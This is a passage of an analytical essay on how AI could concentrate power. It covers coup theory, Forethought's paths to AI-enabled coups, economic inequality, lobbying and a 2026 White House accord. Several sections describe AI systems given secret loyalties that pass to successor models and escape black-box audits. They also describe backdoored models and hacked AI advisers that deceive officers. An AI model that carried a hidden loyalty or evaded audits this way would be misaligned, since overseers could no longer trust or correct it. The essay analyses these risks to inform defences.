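So far, however, citizens have often been able to use the same technology. In 2020 Andrew Maximov, a Belarusian developer living in the United States, showed software that could identify masked riot police from the visible parts of their faces. After Venezuela's disputed election in 2024, journalists there used AI-generated presenters to read the news so that the police could not arrest the person on screen. Bellingcat, an investigative group that works mainly from public and leaked data, used Russian phone and travel records in 2020 to name the security officers who had followed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny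 before he was poisoned. Officials had collected the records, and traders sold them illegally for small sums.

Navalny phoned one of the officers, pretended to be a senior official and got him to describe the operation. Millions of people watched the recording. Police arrested Navalny at the airport when he flew home in January 2021, and he died in an Arctic prison three years later.

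## How a small group could seize power with AI

Surveillance and censorship mainly help people who already govern. Someone who wants to seize power needs the armed forces to fight for them, or at least not intervene, which until now has meant winning over officers. AI could reduce the number of people who must cooperate, possibly to none.

### How coups work without AI

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh tried to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. He compiled data on 471 attempts from 1950 to 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, a situation in which each person wants to do what the others are doing. Other scholars had compared coups to battles, which the stronger side should win, or to elections among officers, which the more popular side should win.

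A colonel who hears that troops have surrounded the presidential palace has to guess what the rest of the army will do. She will defend the president if she expects the others to, but if she expects them to side with the plotters, she will join them or do nothing, because resisting would get her soldiers killed without saving him. The other colonels are making the same guess about her. The same officers, with the same opinions, can therefore save the government or bring it down, depending on what they expect of one another. The historian Danny Orbach (2017) notes in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* that most of the officers Singh interviewed in Ghana said their own politics had little to do with the side they chose.

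Plotters therefore try to look as though they have already won. In an interview for On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh said that they seize the main broadcaster, announce that they are in charge, and hope that saying so makes it true. They occupy parliament because people will notice, though the building has no military value. In the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes another tactic from Singh's book. The plotters call a meeting of senior commanders, declare that everyone present supports the coup, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

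The Turkish officers who tried to overthrow President Erdoğan in July 2016 made the mistake of having a newsreader read out an anonymous statement. A general who showed his face would have convinced more people that he expected to win. They also failed to shut down CNN Türk before Erdoğan used it to speak to the country by video call. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos defeated a coup largely by going on television in his military uniform to oppose it.

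Orbach accepts most of Singh's theory but thinks it gives too little weight to ideology and to civilians. When German officers tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive, and the plot collapsed once the radio announced that he had survived. Junior officers who occupied central Tokyo in February 1936 had some support among the generals until the emperor, whom they regarded as divine, ordered the army to crush them. So officers do back the likely winner, but who they think that is depends on whom they expect other people to obey. A robot soldier would obey an emperor or a constitution only if its makers had trained it to.

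Civilians can also defeat a coup after the army has stood aside. In March 1920 right-wing troops took Berlin in the Kapp Putsch, and the army's leaders refused to fight them. Workers then went on strike across the country, officials refused to cooperate, and the plotters gave up within days. Davidson points out that a new ruler might use sufficiently powerful AI to replace people who refused to work.

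### How often coups happen and succeed

Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne's widely used list of coups includes any illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other state elites to remove the head of government. They class an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days.

About half of all coup attempts succeed, by any of the usual counts. In allAfrica's *Madagascar's Military Power Grab Shows Africa's Coup Problem*, John Chin, who leads the team behind one dataset, counts 601 attempts since 1946, of which 299 succeeded. Africa had 225 of the attempts and 111 of the successes. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed ones between 1945 and early 2026, along with 281 conspiracies. Plotters choose when to act, so these figures don't mean that a coup attempt in a country like Canada would have an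 even chance of success.

Chin also finds that much of the military usually stays neutral until it can see who is winning. Coups succeed 85 per cent of the time when nobody threatens force, but less than 40 per cent of the time when they kill more than a thousand people. Bloodshed is probably more a sign that a coup has weak support than a cause of its failure.

Coups became much rarer after the Cold War. Attempts fell from roughly twelve a year in the 1960s to about three by 2016, according to On the Media, which used research by Powell and Thyne. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* reports that most recent coups have happened in very poor countries, and that a country that has had one coup is more likely to have another. Thailand is an exception to the link with poverty, with around twenty coups since 1932 despite decades of fast growth.

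Africa has had a new wave of coups since 2020. Yekple and Mitkov (2026), in *Why African Publics Turn to Military Coups*, count eleven successful ones by the end of 2025. The most recent major attempt, in Niger on 29 August 2026, failed. Young soldiers who had been fighting jihadists at the front rose against General Tiani, who had taken power in a coup in 2023. Tiani had commanded the presidential guard for twelve years and kept it better equipped than the rest of the army. Loyal forces regained control of the capital, but only with the help of Russia's Africa Corps, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*.

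Military coups are very rare in long-established democracies. Soldiers there expect one another to obey the constitution, so a general who ordered them to arrest the government would have trouble persuading them that the rest of the army supported him.

### Fewer people to persuade

An example shows how automation could change this. Suppose an army has 100 battalions of 600 soldiers each. A plotter needs ten of them to take the capital, and the other 90 will wait to see who wins. If all ten are human, 6,000 soldiers have to obey him. He also has to recruit, say, five officers in each battalion beforehand, and any of these 50 people might report him. If each independently has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 per cent.

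Suppose machines of equal strength replace *m* of the ten battalions, and each automated battalion needs *c* people to run it. The plotter then needs 600 × (10 − *m*) + *c* × *m* people to obey him. The table compares machines that need a staff of 60 per battalion (*c* = 60) with machines that take orders directly from the plotter (*c* = 0). The last column assumes *c* = 0, so he has to recruit officers only in the human battalions.

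| Automated battalions among the ten | People who must obey, with a staff of 60 for each automated battalion | People who must obey, if machines take his orders directly | Chance that no officer reports him |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 36% |
| 5 | 3,300 | 3,000 | 60% |
| 9 | 1,140 | 600 | 90% |
| 10 | 600 | 0 | 100% |

A plotter can need no human help even when machines make up only a tenth of the army. The other 90 battalions could defeat him if they acted together, but each commander would face the same problem as the colonel. Davidson makes a similar point about a fully automated army. He thinks a plotter could succeed if 10 per cent of the army's systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis.

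Needing a staff of 60 rather than 600 makes a large difference, because 600 people could still refuse to take part or warn someone. A plotter gains most from machines that work without anyone else's cooperation.

### What the Forethought researchers assume

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the main account of how such a coup might happen. It considers AI far more capable than the systems of that time. This AI would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, running a government, persuading people and hacking, and could control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers.

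The researchers estimate that if AI systems used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does, an AI company could afford to run between one and ten billion copies by 2030. Working day and night, these would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Each might also do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. For physical work, robots would have to become much cheaper and more capable. The researchers quote an estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which mass production might reduce to less than $1.

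Much of their argument depends on these assumptions, and they acknowledge wide disagreement about whether and when such AI will exist. They try to assume little else. They think a coup could happen in a democracy or an autocracy, and with one company or several leading in AI, though a single leading company would be more dangerous. They also don't assume that anyone has solved alignment.

"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors: institutions might rely on AI that obeys only their leaders, AI systems might have secret loyalties, and a few people might get exclusive access to the most powerful systems. It derives several paths to power from these factors, and four of those paths use military AI.

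| Path | Who could take it | What must go right for them |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI that openly obeys one person | A head of state or a senior officer | The armed forces automate widely, the systems put the leader's orders above the law, and courts and legislators allow it |
| Military AI with a secret loyalty | Most likely the head of a leading AI project; possibly an official, an employee or a foreign state | The loyalty escapes every audit and reaches the armed forces in large numbers |
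| Hacking military AI | Anyone with far better hacking systems than the defenders | Many weapons share the same flaws, and nobody repairs them in time |
| A new force built in secret | The head of an AI company, or a leader who misuses military purchasing | AI designs and makes weapons very quickly, with no human workers to expose the plan |
| A conventional coup with AI help | Senior officers | Other officers trust an AI adviser that the plotters control |
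| Backsliding with AI help | An elected head of state | The leader has better AI than the opposition, and obedient AI replaces independent officials |

### Armies that obey one person

The Forethought researchers think a leader could get a democracy to build an army that obeyed him personally, though they expect many people would object. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he could present personal obedience as the normal chain of command. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether an order is legal. If robots replaced those operators without taking over that task, nobody would check whether orders were legal.

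Davidson thinks a US president might be able to do this legally. The Constitution is clearly meant to limit the president's control over the army, but the people who wrote it did not foresee robots, and Davidson is not confident that its text forbids them from obeying only the president.

It is also hard to say what a robot should do in a constitutional crisis. If the president declared an order lawful and a court disagreed, a robot that obeyed the president might help him stage a coup, but one that refused every doubtful order would be of little use in a war. A threatened government might deploy the robots before answering the question, particularly if a rival country already had them.

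One objection is that automated forces are still small and need many people to run them. Both sides in Ukraine have used huge numbers of drones, but human pilots have flown most of them, and other people have launched, repaired and armed them. The researchers agree that today's systems could not stage such a coup. They expect military competition to push armies to automate, and point out that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. But most of those coups happened in countries where the rest of the army was willing to wait. An army with a long democratic tradition might fight back against a small robot force, so a plotter in such a country would probably need far more than a tenth.

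A leader with an obedient army might hardly have to use it. Davidson imagines a president who gradually ignores the courts and the legislature, sends drones to clear a protest without shooting anyone, and jails an official who refuses to cooperate. People would slowly realise that nobody could stop him. Of all the military paths, this one gives opponents the most warning, because a government would have to decide whom its robots should obey, and legislators, judges and soldiers could contest the decision.

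### Secret loyalties

An AI system with a secret loyalty would appear to serve its owner while working for someone else. The Forethought researchers think the head of a leading AI company or project is the person most likely to create one. Today, that person would need a lot of technical help, and employees would probably notice. If AI systems took over most of the work of developing AI, the head could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him or her. That generation would do the same to its successor, and eventually the armed forces might buy systems with a secret loyalty passed down through several generations.

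In one of their stories, an official named Nathan Reeves runs a government project that develops all of America's most advanced AI. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that obey only him, and these systems secretly make everything they build loyal to him. No outside organisation knows enough to detect this. When the president tries to escalate a conflict with a foreign power, robots surround the White House on Reeves's orders.

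Experiments show that developers can train hidden dispositions into language models. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, reported that they had trained models to behave well until they saw a particular cue and then do something harmful. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models.

Auditors' ability to find such a disposition seems to depend heavily on what they can examine. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth failed, and it could only question the model, without access to its inner workings or training data.

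*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the closest test so far, reports the first test models that secretly favour a particular person or group, though only in a limited range of situations. This kind of loyalty can escape black-box audits, which examine only how a model responds.

For an AI to carry out a coup, its secret loyalty would have to be much broader than the ones in these experiments. The AI would have to recognise opportunities that nobody had foreseen, hide its loyalty through years of ordinary use, and still act on it when controlling a robot. The loyalty would also have to survive in each new generation of AI. The experiments tested none of this. They are good evidence that an army should not trust a supplier who only lets it question a model, but weak evidence about whether someone could secretly control a whole army. A broader loyalty might also be easier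 to find, because it would affect more of what the system does.

Plotters would have trouble checking these systems too. Reeves can't rehearse his coup or ask independent experts whether the robots will obey him. The AI systems that installed the loyalty might have made a mistake, or someone else might have tampered with them. The researchers suggest that a plotter with exclusive access to powerful AI could ask it whether the military systems were loyal enough, but he would then have to trust that AI's answer.

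Davidson accepts that a president who knew his AI was misaligned would be foolish to put it in charge of a robot army. But the president could easily believe it was aligned when it wasn't. His coup might then succeed, and the AI might remove him later. Uncertainty about alignment would therefore deter cautious plotters more than reckless ones. Many past plotters went ahead even though they couldn't check the loyalty of the people they relied on, and about half of them failed.

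### Exclusive access to powerful AI

A small group might not need loyal AI throughout the armed forces if it had much better AI than everyone else. The Forethought researchers give several reasons someone could gain such a lead. Training the best models is becoming so expensive that few companies will be able to afford it, and they cite an estimate that the largest training run would cost more than a billion dollars by early 2027. A company whose AI began to improve itself might quickly pull ahead of its rivals. A government might also merge the leading companies' work into one national project.

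Access could also narrow inside the leading company. It might keep its best hacking and weapons systems from the public, for good reasons, and later from most of its own staff. If AI also replaced its researchers, only a few executives or officials might still use the strongest models. They could hide these models' capabilities, because no law at the time of the report required companies to disclose what their internal models could do.

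With such an advantage, someone might take over the state's weapons. In another of the researchers' scenarios, a president uses secret hacking systems to disable some of his own country's military robots, then uses the rest to impose martial law. Hacking enough robots at once would be difficult, but if one company's AI had designed most of them, they might share the same flaws.

The researchers agree that it would be hard for a small group to take over if everyone had similar AI, because rivals could use theirs to find the flaws first or warn of a plot. But they argue that even a short lead could matter. Companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI were speeding up its own development, a few months might produce an enormous gap in capability.

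The strength of this reply depends on how fast AI improves itself. As of April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The researchers cite this to show that few companies compete at the top, but it also shows that none of the three had kept the lead. Rivals will probably remain close enough to notice a plot and resist it if progress stays gradual, but they may not if it becomes very fast.

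Having similar AI would not protect people from a president whose robots already obeyed him. Davidson thinks such a president could seize power without brilliant strategic advice, because his opponents would need weapons as well as AI.

### A company against its own government

A company that tried to seize power would face the state's police, courts and army. Arms makers have never used their own weapons to take over a modern democracy. Davidson thinks this is mainly because fighter planes need pilots, who are loyal to the state, and because governments buy from several companies, which would all have to conspire. Automation could remove the need for pilots, and one AI company's systems might end up designing most new weapons.

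Private groups have occasionally used force against weak states. In 1911 the American banana trader Samuel Zemurray helped pay for an armed expedition that brought a friendlier president to power in Honduras. Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Russian mercenary company Wagner, had less success against a strong state. In June 2023 his men took over a military headquarters in southern Russia and drove towards Moscow. Few soldiers tried to stop them, but no large part of the army joined them, and Prigozhin called off the march within a day. He died in a plane crash two months later.

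In the Forethought researchers' story about a company, AI systems automate their own development and then nearly all other work. The company earns trillions of dollars and builds factories full of general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break it up, the chief executive orders the robots to make thousands of tiny drones, which attack leading officials and patrol the capital.

This requires a great deal to go right. The company would need materials, electricity and testing for its drones, and a government already worried enough to break it up would presumably be watching its factories. The government could cut off the power or arrest the chief executive. The researchers reply that there would be no workers to expose the plan, and that factories with an ordinary commercial purpose could switch to weapons very quickly. They also think one leading project could do more thinking about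 military technology in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. A company with that advantage might overwhelm its government, but a company with a smaller advantage would probably do better to sell weapons that were secretly loyal to it. Davidson calls corporate coups more speculative because they have so few precedents.

A head of state could build a private force more easily, because he could order robots for a personal guard through the normal purchasing system and nobody would find it odd that a president had a guard.

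### Coups and backsliding with AI advisers

Plotters could also use AI to mislead human soldiers. In one scenario that closely fits Singh's theory, most officers in an army rely on the same AI adviser. The plotters hack it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded. A false message in a trusted private channel might work better than a television broadcast, since officers could not easily tell that it came from the plotters. But officers could still phone one another, and a president could appear on television, as Erdoğan did. The danger would also be smaller if the army used several independent AI advisers, which is one reason the researchers recommend buying AI from more than one supplier.

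An elected leader could use AI to weaken democracy over several years. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack staff. A president could use cheap AI to examine every opponent's taxes, permits and campaign accounts for violations while leaving his supporters alone. He could replace officials who might refuse an improper order, including those who run elections. AI might also cause job losses and political conflict that make voters more willing to accept emergency powers.

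The Forethought researchers imagine a head of state who uses perfectly targeted messages to win landslides and eventually becomes so popular that he can dissolve the legislature. This scenario requires more persuasive power than the evidence supports, since the effects in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues mostly wore off. The plan to replace officials and selectively prosecute opponents depends much less on changing people's minds.

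Seizing power with AI would still require good political judgement. In 2025 Davidson expected AI to become skilled at political strategy later than at programming or mathematics. His reason was that a computer can quickly check a program or a proof, while a political plan may take years to succeed or fail. He also noted that when a leader dismantles democracy, opponents usually fight back.

Venezuela is his main example of a democracy that a series of elected leaders destroyed. It had held competitive elections for four decades when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999. In April 2002, officers who opposed him arrested him and installed a businessman in his place. Chávez's supporters filled the streets, soldiers loyal to him retook the palace, and he was back in office within two days.

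## Rule by a few without a coup

During the April 2002 coup attempt in Caracas, it was clear who was fighting for power. Rose Hadshar thinks most people in a democracy could also lose control of their government without a fight or even an obvious opponent. Of the outcomes people fear from AI, this is the closest to Gross's friendly fascism.

### Honest elections that decide little

In the country that Hadshar described to 80,000 Hours, officials count the votes honestly, but small groups inside the parties choose the candidates beforehand. These groups increasingly rely on AI systems run by large technology companies, and the systems are biased towards candidates who approve of the companies. Nobody has a job, so voters judge the candidates by the state payments they offer and have little reason to ask who sets foreign policy.

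Her article for 80,000 Hours tells a longer story about an invented company, Apex AI. In 2029 Apex builds AI that matches human scientists at AI research. Its competitors, some in China, are only months behind. The US government fears losing to China, so it puts all American AI development under a secret council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers.

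By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president wants to stop Apex from merging with another leading company, because the merged company would control 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI. The council's economic models, which run on Apex technology, predict economic collapse and a Chinese lead if the merger fails, and the president's plan fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger is good for the country. By 2035 the executives could openly take over the council, but it already makes the decisions they want.

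This story combines three mechanisms: a few people command enormous AI workforces, their companies dominate the economy, and almost everyone else loses track of what is going on.

The first mechanism matters because big projects have always needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. An AI workforce would not need persuading, and its owners could use it for politics as well as business, for example to turn the public against an opponent or work out which deals to offer a rival. This would concentrate power only if some people had far more AI than others. Hadshar expects this because the rich can pay for more computing power and companies may keep their best models to themselves. If she is wrong, opponents would have similar workforces and the mechanism would largely fail.

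The economic mechanism starts with the roughly $50 trillion a year, about half of world output, that goes to human labour. Companies whose AI did the same work could collect much of that money. In the most extreme version, one company or country outgrows the rest of the world until it has nearly everything. According to Hadshar, it would need to start with more than half of world output, give up much of its trade, and keep its technology from spreading. No company earns even 1 per cent of world output, so this is a remote possibility. It would take much less for a government to draw most of its revenue from a few AI companies and lose its financial reason to look after everyone else, as the intelligence curse predicts.

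If software improved faster than robots, manual workers could earn more for a while before the change hurt them too. Hadshar hopes they would use that time to demand stronger institutions.

She says the last of the three mechanisms, interference with what people know, is the least studied. Companies and governments might hide what their AI can do, or events might move too quickly for people without the best AI systems to keep up. AI advisers might favour the companies that made them. A company could also run a separate campaign for each member of Congress, with arguments tailored to that member and an offer of AI help at the next election.

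Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, was sceptical, pointing out that people still get most of their news from established outlets and that few would trust ChatGPT to be impartial about OpenAI. Hadshar replied that people may have to rely on AI just to keep up, and that it may matter more where journalists and Supreme Court justices get their information. This is a good reply, since journalists and justices are few and have a great deal to read. But the public has not been easily reassured so far. Two-thirds of American voters in November 2026 thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an exit poll in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Many of them presumably used chatbots made by the companies they distrusted.

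Qureshi also asked how this could happen when almost nobody wants it, not even most of the people who are powerful now. Hadshar answered that change might come too fast, or that voters might care about the wrong thing. People who had lost their wages would probably demand higher payments, and might not think to demand better checks on whoever makes the payments.

### When capital earns almost everything

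Automation could make the owners of capital richer. Suppose a country's income is 100. Workers receive 60, and the owners of companies, land, buildings and machines receive 40. The richest 1 per cent own 35 per cent of this capital, close to estimates for the United States, so they receive 14. If automation reduces the workers' share to 10, the owners of capital receive 90, and the richest 1 per cent get 31.5 of that. Their income from capital has more than doubled, although they own no more of it than before.

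Suppose also that the poorer half of the population own 2 per cent of the capital and earn a quarter of all wages. Before automation they receive 0.8 from capital and 15 from wages, or 15.8 in total. Afterwards they receive 1.8 and 2.5, or 4.3. The table shows how this would change with growth and a 40 per cent tax on all income from capital, with the proceeds paid out equally to everyone by the government.

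| Situation | National income | Richest 1%: income from capital, plus any payment | Poorer half: total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 14 | 15.8 |
| Workers' share falls to 10 | 100 | 31.5 | 4.3 |
| The economy also triples | 300 | 94.5 | 12.9 |
| No growth, but a 40% tax shared equally | 100 | 19.3 | 21.6 |
| Both growth and the tax | 300 | 57.8 | 64.7 |

The American economy triples in the Apex story, but in this example tripling would still leave the poorer half with less income than they started with. Without redistribution, the economy would have to grow almost fourfold just to restore it. So for most people to get richer under Hadshar's scenario, either growth has to be enormous or the government has to share the proceeds.

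In the last row, both groups have about four times as much as before automation. The ratio between them has not grown, and the poorer half would probably be delighted. But the poorer half used to get 95 per cent of their income from wages, and now they get 83 per cent from a payment that the legislature could cut. They have also lost the power to strike. Hadshar expects governments to redistribute some of the gains, but this dependence is one of her main reasons for still worrying. She also doubts that rich countries would share much with poor ones, since they share so little now.

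The result depends most on how far the workers' share falls. In the United States it has dropped by roughly ten percentage points since the 1940s, compared with an assumed drop of fifty in the example. If some essential tasks still needed people, employers might have to pay those workers very well, and the workers' share could stay high.

How much the richest 1 per cent of Americans gain also depends on which capital earns the extra money. AI does not make a family's house more productive, and the richest 1 per cent own about half of all company shares held by households. If shareholders received the whole extra 50, the richest 1 per cent would receive 39 rather than 31.5. Competition between AI companies could counter this by lowering prices, which would help customers.

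Wider ownership could do as much as a tax. If the richest 1 per cent owned about 16 per cent of the capital instead of 35, automation would leave their income from it at 14 per cent. A public fund could also own 40 per cent of everyone's capital and pay equal dividends, which would give the same figures as the tax. A legislature might find it harder to break up such a fund than to lower a tax rate. But the fund's managers would control its shareholder votes, and whoever appointed them would gain a great deal of power over business.

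### Does money become control?

Very unequal incomes would give a few people control of a country only if money bought them political power. The sociologist Robert Michels thought that a few people, rich or not, end up in control of any large organisation. In *Political Parties* (1911), he studied the German Social Democrats because a party devoted to equality should have been the hardest case for his theory.

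A party with hundreds of thousands of members can't decide everything at meetings, so it hires officials. The officials learn how to run the party and come to control its newspapers and money. Most members are busy, and grateful that someone else does the work. In time the leaders care more about preserving the party and their jobs in it than about its original aims. Michels called this the iron law of oligarchy. He lost faith in democracy and joined Mussolini's Fascist party in the 1920s.

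Michels's iron law of oligarchy has exceptions. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman showed in *Union Democracy* (1956) that the American printers' union had two lasting parties that regularly voted each other out. But the leaders of an AI company that had automated most of its jobs would not need staff the way Michels's leaders needed their officials and members.

Employees of AI companies still have considerable power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. In 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a planned $25 million donation to a group that opposes strict AI regulation after many employees objected, as NDTV Profit reports. Neither protest would have worked if OpenAI could have replaced the employees who protested with its own AI.

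The best-known evidence on whether money shapes government policy comes from a 2014 article by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, "Testing Theories of American Politics". They collected 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to federal policy, asked between 1981 and 2002. For each proposal, they estimated what people on middle incomes and people at the 90th percentile of income each wanted. They also recorded which side the main interest groups took and whether the government made the change within four years.

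Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people made almost no difference to government policy once they accounted for the influence of affluent people and interest groups, both of which mattered a good deal. The government adopted 18 per cent of proposals that one in five affluent people supported, and 45 per cent of those that four in five supported. Many newspapers concluded that the United States was an oligarchy.

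Other researchers disputed the result. The two income groups usually want the same things, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes the government is following. Omar Bashir used simulated data in 2015 to show that the statistical test tends to underestimate the influence of people on middle incomes. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien looked at the same proposals and found that majorities of both groups agreed on about nine in ten. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle group 47 per cent.

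The figure of 47 per cent is close to an even split, which makes the claim of oligarchy look much too strong. Gilens has argued that people on middle incomes mostly get what they want because richer people happen to want it too, which he calls democracy by coincidence. The figure fits poorly with his argument, though it gives the same weight to a minor rule and a major tax cut.

Using this work to predict rule by a handful of people also has a simpler problem. The 90th percentile of household income was about $146,000 in 2012. People with that income may want quite different things from billionaires, whom surveys hardly ever reach.

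Voters in Hadshar's country would find democracy by coincidence very hard to notice. As long as the owners of AI wanted rising incomes and low crime, the voters would get both, and would have good reason to think the government was listening to them. They would discover that it was not listening only when they wanted something the owners didn't want.

The Stanford economist Mordecai Kurz thinks private economic power is already damaging democracy. His book *Private Power and Democracy's Decline* (2026) blames free-market policies and monopolistic technologies, which have enriched many people but also driven inequalities that harm workers, according to New Books Network's *Are Capitalism and Democracy Fundamentally Incompatible?*. His remedy, as described in endorsements on the book's Penguin Random House page, combines limits on monopoly with policies to reduce inequality and make work more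 secure. This goes further than the tax in the worked example, which would redistribute some of a monopoly's profits. Kurz wants to stop the monopoly from making those profits, which would also leave it with less to spend on politics.

His explanation fits some countries better than others. Hungary, Turkey and Venezuela lost much of their democracy without technology giants of their own. South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s, when a few family-owned conglomerates already dominated its economy. Its courts later jailed the head of the largest, Samsung, for bribing the president, but the government pardoned him in 2022, saying that the economy needed him. South Korea's experience suggests that concentrated wealth does not have to destroy democracy, though it can win the wealthy lenient treatment.

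### Business and government in 2026

The easiest way to test Gross's theory is to ask whether governments ever adopt policies that the largest companies oppose, and what happens to people who organise against those companies. The United States in 2026 is a good test case because a few companies lead in AI and have close dealings with the White House.

The chip and data centre industries are concentrated, and investors expect this concentration to be profitable. Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, was worth $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 and about $6 trillion in October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

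The companies that build the leading models are in a less secure position. Anthropic took in nearly $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and OpenAI $10 billion, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. The figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud companies and OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them. OpenAI also made an operating loss of $10.9 billion, more than its revenue, so it depends heavily on its investors, and it can't raise prices much while a rival sells something similar.

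Open models, which anyone can download and run, further limit the power of the leading AI companies. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. If that lag holds, no company can keep today's capabilities to itself for long. But people still need data centres to run large models at scale, so open models do much less to weaken the owners of chips and computing power.

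All of these companies are spending more on lobbying. Between July and September 2026, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, each a record for the company. Together they reported $5.8 million. Infobae also cites an estimate of $7.5 million from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, and attributes the difference to the companies' accounting methods. By the group's count, spending was 61 per cent higher than a year earlier. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and an antitrust exemption that would let competitors share information.

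The companies and their owners spent far more on the November elections. Two networks of political groups fought over AI regulation. Leading the Future, whose backers include Brockman and the investor Marc Andreessen, wants light federal rules and spent at least $54 million. Public First, whose backers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Elon Musk spent over $445 million on the elections as a whole, according to NDTV Profit.

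Their most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him in the Democratic primary, Public First spent $15 million for him, and he lost. Of the 48 candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 won, but many of them were in safe seats and would probably have won without its help. Shortly before the vote, Sledge (2026) calculated from federal records, in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* for The Intercept, that the two networks had put only 5 per cent of their direct spending into contested general-election races. Campaign-finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become.

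Musk did worse. He spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all of the statewide races, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in Politico. These defeats are good evidence that the very rich can't simply buy American elections. They are not quite as reassuring as they look, because Musk can easily afford to keep losing when $445 million is only about a two-thousandth of his fortune, the same share as $100 for a family with $200,000 in savings.

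Money may also have more influence in Congress than in elections. A bill has to pass the House, usually win 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and avoid a presidential veto, so a lobby that opposes it has several chances to stop it. An industry that wants to keep the existing rules can get its way even if many of the candidates it backs lose.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to monitor their most advanced models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to break into other systems. At each company, an internal team and then an outside auditor would check that this monitoring worked, and an independent board committee would oversee the process. The accord creates no new legal requirements, according to Infosecurity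 Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Trump called the controls he signed with major AI executives "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*. Constitutions usually give somebody the power to enforce them, but these controls are voluntary. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in Axios' *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

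This agreement resembles what Gross described. The country's leading companies and its president agreed on how to govern a powerful technology, and the legislature had no part in it. The companies also promised to meet regularly and write safety standards together. That may be sensible, but it could also help them act as a bloc or write standards that small competitors can't afford to meet.

The accord still fits friendly fascism poorly, because it places duties on the companies, however weak, and doesn't help anyone repress their critics. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they later agreed with officials to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and to try to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Whether they meet those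 dates will show a little about how much a moral obligation influences what they do.

Part of the same government is also investigating the companies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, has demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and privacy. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies might use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. But Ferguson is also a vice chair of the president's AI task force, so he is not checking the alliance from outside. The investigation would be better evidence of a check on the companies if it ended in a penalty they had tried hard to avoid.

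State and local governments provide better evidence against Gross. New York, California and Colorado have all passed AI laws, although Leading the Future's funders oppose state regulation. In November, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres. Scott Wiener, the main author of California's law, and Manny Rutinel, the main author of Colorado's, won seats in Congress. Bores lost his primary, but on election night he could still tell reporters that the industry's support was "kryptonite" for a campaign. Gross expected people like Bores to be watched or jailed if they could not be bought.

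Governments in the United States sometimes defy the largest AI companies, and people can organise against those companies safely. The alliance looks strongest in Washington, where blocking a law is easy and the president has preferred voluntary promises. That gives the companies a good deal of power over federal AI policy, but they are far from controlling the country.

### The case that this is ordinary politics

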